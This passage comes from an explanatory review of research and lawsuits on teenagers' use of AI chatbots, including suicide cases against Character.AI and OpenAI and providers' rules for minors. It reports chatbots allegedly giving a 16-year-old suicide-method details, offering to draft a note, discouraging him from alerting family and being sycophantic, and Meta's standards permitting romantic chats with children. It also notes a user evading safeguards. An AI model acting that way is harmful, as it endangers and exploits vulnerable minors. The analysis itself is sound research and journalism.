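A quarter of users found the advice very helpful, two thirds found it somewhat helpful and 8% found it not helpful. These ratings are hard to interpret. McBain and colleagues suggest that flattery may explain some of the satisfaction, and some teenagers may have answered "somewhat helpful" out of politeness. The survey did not measure whether anyone's mood or behaviour improved.

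More worryingly, 63% of those who had sought advice had told nobody about it. While 28% had told a friend, only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. If a chatbot gives a teenager bad advice, usually no adult knows enough to notice. But the question was about telling people that they used a chatbot, so some of these teenagers may have told a parent about the problem without mentioning ChatGPT.

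Chatbots also reach people who are getting other help. Respondents who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months had almost twice the odds of having asked a chatbot, after adjusting for age, sex, race and region (odds ratio 1.89, 95% CI 1.18 to 3.03). The obvious explanation is that people who are struggling seek help in several places. The finding counts against the simplest version of the fear that chatbots replace professionals, but it can't show whether some users would have gone to a doctor sooner without a chatbot.

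The survey's main weakness is its small size. Only 184 people in the main analysis had sought advice from a chatbot, and 106 of them were minors, so comparisons among users are very uncertain. Black users had more than five times the odds of White users of seeking advice at least monthly, but the analysis included only 16 Black users, and the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 20.7. Zuromski and colleagues mistakenly cite this as showing that Black youth are five times more likely to use chatbots for mental-health support. Black respondents were, if anything, slightly less likely than White respondents to have done so at all. The survey also didn't ask which chatbot people used, and 42% of the people invited didn't reply.

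### What minors type, and what they report

Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, studied keystrokes to avoid the problem of self-report. Aura, which sells a parental-monitoring app, offers an optional keyboard that records what a child types. The researchers, six of whom work for Aura, analysed the text that 3,363 children typed into 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025. They grouped it into "user-app-days", each covering everything one child typed into one app on one day, and used a language model to label the themes in each. The labels had good but not perfect agreement with 360 records coded by people.

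| Theme | Share of users who ever did it | Share of user-app-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use as a tool (questions, homework, images) | 83% | 62% |
| Friend-like conversation | 25% | 6% |
| Violence, including in fiction | 21% | 15% |
| General role-play | 18% | 9% |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% |
| Practice for real social situations | 15% | 3% |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12% | 3% |
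| Support for anger or frustration | 8% | 1% |

The share of children who sought support for sadness or anxiety is close to the 12% of teens who reported emotional support in the surveys described earlier. These children sought it on an average of about three user-app-days in nine months, compared with twelve for sexual role-play among those who did it. Parents and researchers who worry mainly about teenagers using chatbots as therapists may be overlooking sexual role-play as a more absorbing use. However, some children may also work through distress in role-play, which the researchers would not have coded as seeking support.

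Younger children's chats looked riskier. Among users under 12, sexual role-play appeared on 11–19% of user-app-days (one user on one app for one day) and violence on 15–24%. Among those aged 16 and 17, violence appeared on 6–8%, while use as a tool reached 80%. Most 11-year-olds have no chatbot app on their phone, so those who do are an unusual group, and their parents may have installed monitoring because they were already concerned. Some of the users recorded as the youngest children were probably adults or older siblings on a shared tablet. The figures therefore don't show that an average 11-year-old is more likely than a 16-year-old to engage in sexual role-play with a chatbot.

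The logs also contain only the child's half of each conversation, so nobody can tell whether the child or the chatbot introduced the sexual or violent content. They exclude Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI because Maheux and colleagues counted only apps whose main purpose is chatting with AI. The logs establish that minors had these conversations, but they include no measure of health, so they can't be used to determine whether the conversations did harm.

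Hinduja and Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about their experiences with chatbots. An announcement from Hinduja's university, Florida Atlantic, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, notes that 13-year-olds reported higher rates of several harms than older teens. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 47% of chatbot users had experienced at least one harm. A chatbot had asked 32% for personal information that made them uncomfortable, 23% had felt manipulated or pressured, and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

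If accurate, the survey's figure would mean that about 9% of all American teenagers had received encouragement to self-harm from a chatbot, since six in ten had used one. That seems too high. In the keystroke data, only 12% of users ever sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness, and it would be odd if more teenagers received encouragement to self-harm than sought such support. The two samples differ, and some of the encouragement could have come up in violent role-play, where one character might tell another to hurt himself. Some teenagers also give joke answers to surveys, which inflates the figures for rare events much more than for common ones. The survey is good evidence that many teenagers have had exchanges with chatbots that disturbed them, but its estimate of how often chatbots encourage self-harm needs checking against full transcripts.

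### Studies that follow minors or experiment with them

Nagata and colleagues call longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited" and cite only one longitudinal study of anxiety and depression. In a 2024 study, Huang and colleagues followed a large group of Chinese adolescents and fitted a cross-lagged model like the one above. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI (d was positive), but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression (b was not detectably different from zero). Two motives for using AI, escaping from problems and finding social contact, partly explained the link from anxiety and depression to dependence.

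This is the best available evidence of reverse causation among minors. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* contrasts a one-way result of this kind with research on internet addiction, in which mental-health problems and addiction each predicted the other. This evidence does not show that chatbots are harmless, however. Huang and colleagues asked about AI in general, not only chatbots that talk like a person, and the products have changed considerably since. Nagata and colleagues report the direction of the effects without their size, so it is hard to tell how large a harm the study could have missed. An average near zero could also hide a few teenagers who got much worse among many who were fine.

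Nagata and colleagues still suggest that distress may lead young people to use chatbots and that heavy use may then make the distress worse. They base the second part on theory, case reports and research on adults and other media, and the only longitudinal result they cite for adolescents goes against it. The two-way influence is plausible, however, and clinicians may have good reason to act on it.

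Experiments with minors are just as scarce, and most address narrower questions. The experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier measured what 11- to 15-year-olds thought of two chatbot transcripts, not the effects of using a chatbot. Nagata and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which adolescents took more risks after an on-screen avatar encouraged them to, and fewer after one discouraged them. This suggests that a program's advice can change what adolescents do, at least in the short run, but an avatar in an experiment is very different from a character someone has talked to for months.

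There are more trials of chatbots as treatment. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gathered randomised trials that tested whether chatbots relieve distress or encourage healthy behaviour in adolescents and young adults. These trials are useful for designing therapy apps but are poor evidence about Character.AI or ChatGPT, because therapeutic chatbots usually operate under tight controls and with clinicians involved, as Nagata and colleagues point out. Pooling adolescents with young adults also makes it harder to tell how the chatbots affected minors. Such trials are also difficult to complete. *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Japanese trial for young people on psychiatric waiting lists, for whom a chatbot might be better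 than nothing, was terminated.

The adult trials in the previous section can't fill this gap, however large they are, because some of the most important outcomes are specific to adolescence. Nagata and colleagues cite research that puts the peak age of onset for mental disorders at 14.5, so a trial of 40-year-olds will include few people whose first disorder is just starting. Adults have also mostly learned how to make up after a quarrel, and a month of using a chatbot is unlikely to undo that. An adult who wants to see a therapist can book an appointment, but a 14-year-old often has to tell a parent first, and may have turned to the chatbot to avoid doing so.

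### What is known about suicide risk

The review by Zuromski and colleagues covers general assistants and companion chatbots but not apps designed for therapy. It finds that chatbots' replies to explicit statements such as "I want to end it" have improved. Their replies are worse when the risk is indirect or ambiguous, or emerges gradually over many messages, which is how adolescents often talk about it. Companion chatbots tend to do worse than general assistants. Nearly all of this evidence comes from messages that researchers wrote themselves, usually with one message and one reply per test.

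No one knows how human-like chatbots affect young people. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective studies, which follow people forward in time, on whether chatbots change young users' suicide risk, willingness to seek help or use of treatment. News reports and court cases describe individual deaths, but they can't show how common such deaths are or how many teenagers a chatbot may have talked out of harming themselves.

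Researchers also don't know whether crisis referrals work. Many tests treat a hotline number as a sign of a safe reply, but no study has checked whether young people call it. In interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none reported contacting a crisis line after the chatbot suggested one, and some found the suggestion distressing. People who called and felt better may be less likely to turn up in such a study, so this doesn't show that referrals are useless. Still, a high score for giving referrals is weak evidence that a chatbot protects anyone.

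A chatbot that responds kindly could harm teenagers by making them feel that they have already got help, so they might put off seeking it elsewhere. Zuromski and colleagues worry that symptoms may get worse during the delay. The high ratings in the McBain survey are equally compatible with this and with the advice being good. Researchers could tell the two apart by recording when users first told an adult or saw a professional, and comparing this with when similar teenagers who didn't use a chatbot did so.

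Human help isn't a very firm standard for comparison. Text-based crisis services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts. Zuromski and colleagues acknowledge this gap, although they work for one of these services, Crisis Text Line.

One proposal is to follow adolescents at high risk, for instance after a hospital stay, with short questionnaires several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and who or what they had turned to. Participants could also share their chat transcripts. This would show whether they tend to feel worse before or after using the chatbot, which a survey every six months could not. The study would not be a randomised trial, but it would be feasible and would cover the teenagers people worry about most.

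### The case for chatbots as a route to care

Schleider and Morris think the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots for emotional support is out of date because teenagers already do, and that the question now is how a chatbot should respond when a teenager mentions feeling hopeless. They argue that refusing to talk or reciting a hotline number protects the company but may leave the teenager with no usable help. Open-ended, therapy-style conversation is unpredictable and may encourage dependence. They propose that the chatbot act as a "bridge" by recognising the distress, offering a short, structured exercise outside the chat, and then helping the teenager towards human care.

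These exercises, called digital single-session interventions, typically take about ten minutes and teach a single idea or skill. Because the content is fixed, researchers can test it once and know what every user will get, which is impossible with a chatbot that writes a new reply each time.

These exercises have been tested on minors. In a large randomised trial by Schleider and colleagues (2022), adolescents with raised symptoms of depression did one of two online sessions or a supportive comparison activity. Three months later, depressive symptoms had fallen more in both session groups than in the comparison group. In another randomised study, people who received an enhanced single session in a crisis were more than twice as likely to use the resources offered as people who got only a standard crisis-line message, and their hopelessness fell further. That is encouraging, though most people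 may still not have used the resources. In a later study of 12 such sessions in American adults, all 12 had immediate benefits, but only some had effects that lasted for the four weeks of follow-up.

The sessions reached people through websites and social media, so none of this research tests whether a chatbot can move a teenager from the middle of a conversation into a session. A girl who has spent an hour telling a sympathetic character about her father may not want to leave for a ten-minute exercise, and may feel that the character is getting rid of her. The chatbot would also have to notice her distress before offering anything, and chatbots are worst at noticing the indirect hints that adolescents tend to give. The plan might therefore work best for the teenagers who are already the easiest to identify.

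The authors also have a stake in the answer. Morris is chief executive of Koko, a mental-health nonprofit that has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI to support their users, and Schleider is an unpaid adviser to it. Both worked on some of the studies they cite. They disclose all this, and the randomised results still count as evidence, but replication by people with no connection to Koko would strengthen the case.

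The proposal is easy to test. A provider could randomly show distressed users either its usual crisis referral or the same referral with a short exercise, then compare how many contacted a service and how they felt a week later. Everyone would still get the help they would get today. Outside researchers can't run this trial alone, because the companies control the chatbots and hold the data on which links people click.

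## Whether a chatbot caused a death

A court hearing a family's lawsuit may have to decide why a particular teenager died, which studies of thousands of teenagers can't establish. In each of the two American cases that have shaped the dispute, the family of a boy who died by suicide blames a chatbot he had confided in. No jury seems to have decided a case of this kind, so most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from court papers written to argue one side.

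### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 and had been struggling with his mental health when he died in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleges that his conversations with a character inspired by *Game of Thrones* damaged his mental health and led to his death.

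People who discuss the case most often cite the last exchange. According to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries for law students, Garcia's son asked the character whether she wanted him to come home to her, the character said yes, and he died moments later. This is weak evidence that the chatbot promoted suicide as such. The reply reads as an invitation to die to anyone who knew what he was planning, but a language model continuing a love story would probably also answer yes if the text so far gave "home" its ordinary meaning. The exchange better supports the complaint that the design was at fault, because a product built for romantic role-play couldn't distinguish role-play from an emergency. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) made a wider complaint about design, objecting to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

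In January 2025 Character Technologies asked the judge to throw out the case. Its legal arguments were that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech and, alternatively, that the app is a service rather than a product. When ruling on such a request, an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the company didn't yet have to say whether its chatbot had contributed to the death.

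### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes his chats at length. The public record is therefore much fuller than in Garcia's case, though the lawyers chose the quotations.

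They allege that he began telling ChatGPT about his anxiety and numbness in late 2024, and that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, often past two in the morning. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide, offered to draft a suicide note, and answered technical questions about his preparations on his last night. They also allege that when he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". When he later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to.

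The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's safety classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet OpenAI never stopped a conversation. The last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0%. If these figures are right, OpenAI had plenty of warning over those months, but its classifier missed the most urgent sign.

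The lawyers count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, and suggest that the chatbot kept pressing the subject. This comparison is also less informative than it looks, because ChatGPT's replies are usually longer than the messages they answer, and every referral to a suicide hotline would probably add to its total.

OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called Adam's death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. The filing also said he had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to a summary in MLex's *OpenAI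 answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's further claim that he disguised his intentions to get around the warnings.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline one day and offer to draft a suicide note another. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said the family's excerpts "require more context" and gave the court further chats under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check when the 100 referrals came, or whether ChatGPT continued with the dangerous subject straight afterwards.

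### The causal argument

To hold a company liable for a death, the families need to show more than that its chatbot gave appalling replies. They also need to show that the death wouldn't have happened without the chatbot, that the company could have foreseen the harm, that a safer design was available, and that the company, not the user, is responsible.

OpenAI's best evidence that Adam might have died that spring without any chatbot is his history of suicidal thoughts. Even the family's complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, five years earlier. He had also recently lost his grandmother and his dog, and many other influences on a teenager never appear in a chat log.

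The family can reply that most people who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide, and that he had lived with his for years before he confided in ChatGPT. Courts also generally hold a defendant who caused a harm responsible for its full extent, even if the victim was already fragile. But the family would still have to prove that he would not have died without ChatGPT.

The answer also depends on what ChatGPT is compared with. In a design-defect claim, the natural comparison is the same chatbot without the defect. If ChatGPT had only withheld information about methods, Adam might have found it elsewhere within minutes. The exchange about leaving a sign for his family is better evidence for the parents, because a different reply might have led someone to come into his room in time. It is probably the most important passage in the complaint, if the full log confirms it.

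Statistics are unlikely to settle the matter. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that something is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. If chatbot use multiplies the risk of suicide by R, then the share of suicides among users that wouldn't otherwise have happened is roughly

(R − 1) / R

Suppose chatbots raised the risk of suicide by a fifth, so that R = 1.2. One in six suicides among users would then be due to chatbots, which would be a public-health disaster. Yet the statistics alone would give only a 17% probability that a chatbot caused any particular user's suicide. That probability passes 50% only when R is above 2. The formula is also too simple if chatbots prevent some suicides and cause others, because R reflects only the net effect. Nobody has measured R for chatbots, and it could be below 1. Each family therefore has to rely on its child's logs and on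 witnesses who knew the child.

**Could the company have foreseen it?** In a filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. When a woman sued OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, the company similarly said it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

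Foreseeability seems to be OpenAI's weakest point in the Raine case. The legal test is generally whether a company could foresee a kind of harm, not whether it could predict one person's death. OpenAI had rules for conversations about self-harm from 2022, so it clearly expected them, and it has since published estimates of how many users show signs of distress. The more than 100 referrals OpenAI cites in its defence are good evidence that ChatGPT offered help, but they also weaken its position because they imply that the conversations repeatedly looked dangerous. Any attempt by the user to disguise his intent can explain only the messages in which it worked.

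The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design, making ChatGPT stop conversations about suicide as firmly as it already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. They add that OpenAI's guidelines before May 2024 required the model to refuse self-harm content. OpenAI then introduced rules requiring it to give users space to feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation".

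The best objection is that a flat refusal may be worse, because someone in distress can take it as dismissal. The old rule may also have been narrower than the lawyers claim. It covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a boy saying he feels hopeless. It is also much easier to recognise a song than to distinguish despair from a question about a novel.

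A chatbot can keep listening to someone while withholding methods and declining to draft a suicide note, and a company can have a person review an account after the twentieth flag in a week, so the family doesn't need to defend blanket refusal. The complaint also cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The model gave an acceptable answer every time to single messages asking for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The results and the acknowledgment are good evidence that the design had a fault that better testing would have found, but OpenAI published both after Adam's death, so they don't establish what it knew in April.

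OpenAI relies partly on its terms of use to dispute its responsibility for Adam's death. Gizmodo reports that the terms required him to have a parent's permission and prohibited him from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. An older and stronger argument is that suicide is a person's own act and so breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. Courts have often accepted this argument, with exceptions.

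The terms of use are a weak defence. A person in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to stop because of a contract clause, and ChatGPT had allegedly stored in its memory that Adam was 16. The argument that he chose freely is more serious, but it is weaker for a minor, especially if the chatbot helped to produce his state of mind. The families don't need to show that the company alone was responsible, because California juries can divide fault by percentages. OpenAI itself says in its filing that misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part". A jury could find that Adam's illness, his own decisions and ChatGPT all contributed.

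### Product, service or speech

A judge may have to settle two legal questions before a jury hears the case. The first is whether a chatbot is a product. Under strict product liability, a family has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the chatbot is a service, the family has to prove carelessness as well. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. The claims for negligence and wrongful death will probably depend on causation, according to the same article, so even if a court ruled that a chatbot is a product, families would still face the hardest part of the case, which is proving that it caused the death.

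The other question is whether a chatbot's output is speech. The First Amendment limits when American courts can award damages for speech, as well as when the government can ban it. In its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently rejected claims over harmful speech in the media, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the company also argued in the motion that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to receive what the chatbots produce.

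On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Mealey's *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025) reported that she treated the app as a product under Florida law, at least for claims about its design. According to Futurism, she allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI, its two founders and Google, but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

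The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", as quoted by Middle Tennessee State University. Mealey's reported this as a ruling that chatbot output is not protected, which goes too far. She objected that the company had listed other protected media without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. For example, Mondaq explains that people speak to other players through video game characters, and the judge wasn't convinced that chatbots communicate in a similar way. She left the company free to return to the question and let it assert its users' right to receive the output. This is slightly odd, since that right seems to presuppose that the output is speech.

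AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the decision "misses the mark", and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the court's analysis "cursory". The critics have a point, because people write the characters and train the models, and users get stories and ideas from the replies much as they would from a novel. But a novelist chooses every sentence, and nobody at Character Technologies chose or read the word "yes" before Sewell saw it. Even if every reply were protected speech, a company might still lose a claim about its product's design, because a missing age check or an unsent alert is not a message to the user.

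One trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind the California courts that will hear the Raine case. FIRE notes that a company has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns that early wins like Garcia's may give families false hope about the outcome.

OpenAI has also raised a defence under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The law looks hard to apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI's own model generated the replies.

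### The January 2026 settlement

Garcia's case never went to trial. A court filing on January 7, 2026 disclosed that she had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreement as "in principle". The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

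The terms were not available when the news broke. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers said in a joint statement that they would keep working together on youth safety, ABC 17 News reported.

It is tempting to read a settlement as an admission, but a company may have good reason to pay even when it expects to win. Suppose its lawyers put the chance of losing at 10%, a loss would cost $30 million, and the trial itself would cost $4 million. Going to trial then has an expected cost of

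0.1 × $30 million + $4 million = $7 million

and any settlement below that saves money. (These numbers are invented.) A real company would also count the bad publicity and the internal documents it might have to disclose. A family may settle a strong case too, because a trial could mean years of delay and days of questions about their child's illness.

So we can learn little from the settlement payments about whether the chatbot caused any of the deaths, even if the amounts become public. No expert had to tell a jury what would have happened without the chatbot, or defend that answer under cross-examination. The settlement also removed the most obvious chance for a higher court to review Judge Conway's ruling on speech.

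### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI is now the more likely defendant in a first trial. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, which had represented Garcia, filed seven suits against it on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven people had died by suicide, including the teenager, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

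On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate these suits with Raine and four others, twelve in all, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge manage related cases and rule once on questions they share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. Each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, although Raine was filed months before most of the others.

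By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In those suits, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Other private suits are moving separately. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a suit over an adult's death should not be dismissed just because his family had also sued in a California state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Nine states have also sued OpenAI, but their suits mostly accuse it of misleading the public and don't depend on proving the cause of one death (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

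One of the newest private cases concerns a boy who, according to his father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), had no history of mental-health problems. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father's suit alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias into dark philosophical conversations, that it did not end the conversation when he asked in late March whether he should kill himself, and that it later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. The lawyers also say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

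If that is right, OpenAI can't point to years of earlier suicidal thoughts as it did with Adam. But "no history" may only mean that no adult knew of one, and many teenagers hide their distress. A troubled boy might also seek out dark philosophy, in which case ChatGPT would have responded to his mood rather than caused it. The order of the messages in a full transcript would confirm or refute the family's claim that ChatGPT raised the existential ideas unprompted.

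Even a very disturbing transcript may not show that a chatbot caused a death. ChatGPT has so many users that some die by suicide every week for reasons unconnected with it. A few of them will have talked to it about death shortly before, and lawyers will naturally bring the cases with the worst conversations. A jury would have to look for evidence that a reply changed what the person did next, for example that he dropped a plan to confide in a parent after ChatGPT advised against it.

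## What providers' written rules allow a chatbot to say to a minor

Part of the Raine family's case concerns a change OpenAI made in 2024 to its rules for conversations about self-harm. These rules are part of a behaviour policy, a document setting out how a provider's chatbot should respond to different kinds of message. A policy for minors might forbid flirting, or require the chatbot to suggest a trusted adult when a user seems distressed. OpenAI publishes a long policy, while the public knows Meta's mostly from leaks.

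### How a written rule reaches the model

A written rule does not affect a language model's behaviour until the provider implements it. A provider can do this in roughly four ways, which can be combined.

The first works through labellers, the people who write sample replies and compare pairs of the model's own. The first draft of OpenAI's main behaviour policy, the Model Spec, was published as *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) and meant as guidelines for researchers and labellers. Suppose the policy forbids claims of feeling. A labeller who sees "I missed you today" beside "How did the exam go?" should mark the second as better. Training on thousands of such choices makes replies like the first less likely. Because the model learns from the labellers' choices rather than the rule, it also learns their mistakes.

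A provider can also train the model on the text of the rules. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches a model its written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. A third method is to put rules in the system prompt, which the provider can change in an afternoon. But after two hours of role-play, the system prompt may be a very small part of the text the model is continuing.

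Lastly, an output filter is a classifier that reads the finished reply and can block it if the other methods have failed. It works best on problems visible in a single message, such as an explicit sentence, and much less well on an attachment that builds over weeks.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the policy. The company usually writes the policy for up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind it. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation that users create. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. *SpecEval* (2025), a research project that checks models against their makers' policies, also found gaps, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to teenagers or to OpenAI.

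Even a small error rate matters in long conversations. If a model follows a rule in 99% of the replies where it applies, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one breach in 100 such replies is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In real conversations, a chatbot's replies depend on what it has already said. Once it has called a girl "my love", further breaches probably become more likely.

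A written rule is still useful to outsiders. If a chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old, the rule helps them tell whether the company failed to enforce its own policy or chose to allow the flirting.

### Meta's leaked standards

That distinction is why a leaked internal Meta document caused an outcry in August 2025. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Horwitz reported on it for Reuters, and Meta confirmed it was genuine.

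The document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It also allowed them to describe a child's attractiveness, and in one sample reply the chatbot told a shirtless eight-year-old that their body was a "masterpiece". It barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* covers a further limit on describing sexual actions. The document also barred Meta AI from giving definitive health advice with words like "I recommend".

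According to eWeek, the document had a section on users who describe themselves as children, so Meta can't easily say it failed to consider age when writing the passage. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* (Bellan, 2025) describes a sample reply to a user in high school.

Members of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. After Reuters asked about them, Meta removed the parts that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said Meta already prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

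Somebody chose the age limit of 13 and wrote examples on either side of it, so it's hard to believe the rule was a simple mistake, even though the approvers may not have read all 200 pages closely. Meta's better defence is that the document set a minimum standard for replies. It stated that acceptable replies weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so Meta may never have wanted a chatbot to produce them.

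The problem with this defence is that when two replies in training both meet the minimum standard, labellers have to choose between them on other grounds, and people tend to prefer the warmer one. A rule that only permits romantic talk could therefore end up encouraging it. Labellers who followed the document had no reason to object to such replies, though it doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots spoke to children this way.

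Meta declined to give Reuters the corrected version. Later that month, it announced a stricter interim approach in which its chatbots would avoid discussing self-harm or romance with teens, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*. Business Insider then obtained revised guidelines that contractors were reportedly using to train the chatbots, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*.

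Meta had tolerated romance between its chatbots and children a few weeks earlier, but its revised guidelines ban romantic role-play and flirtation with minors. They also ban advice to minors about romantic or intimate physical contact with another person, such as holding hands or hugging (TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025)). This rules out fairly innocent advice about teenage romance, such as whether a 15-year-old should hold somebody's hand at the cinema. The guidelines do allow a chatbot to discuss the sexual abuse of children as a topic, which seems right, since a child who is being abused may need to ask what is happening to them.

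In October 2025 Meta announced a broader standard for teens, based on the American film rating PG-13, which warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Under this standard, Meta's AI products should not give teens replies that would feel out of place in a PG-13 film. Parents can easily understand this, and it gives labellers a rough idea of how much swearing or violence to allow. But it is a poor guide to companionship. Plenty of PG-13 films contain the line "I love you", but a chatbot would be saying it directly to the teenager. Meta's separate ban on romantic role-play has to cover such cases.

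These rules may have changed again. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its safeguards for teens, including some that involve chatbots.

### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI added a section for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025, eight months after Adam Raine's death. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. The model should put a teen's safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and sources of help, avoid both condescending to teens and treating them as adults, and be clear about what teens can expect. The American Psychological Association commented on a draft at OpenAI's request.

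The first commitment matters most because most rules in the Model Spec are defaults, which a user can change by asking. For example, ChatGPT should generally insult a user who asks it to for fun. Users can't change a smaller set of hard rules, and OpenAI groups the Under-18 Principles with these. So a teenager shouldn't be able to get ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend by asking, or by insisting that it's only a game. The limits apply even when a teen presents a request as fiction, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*.

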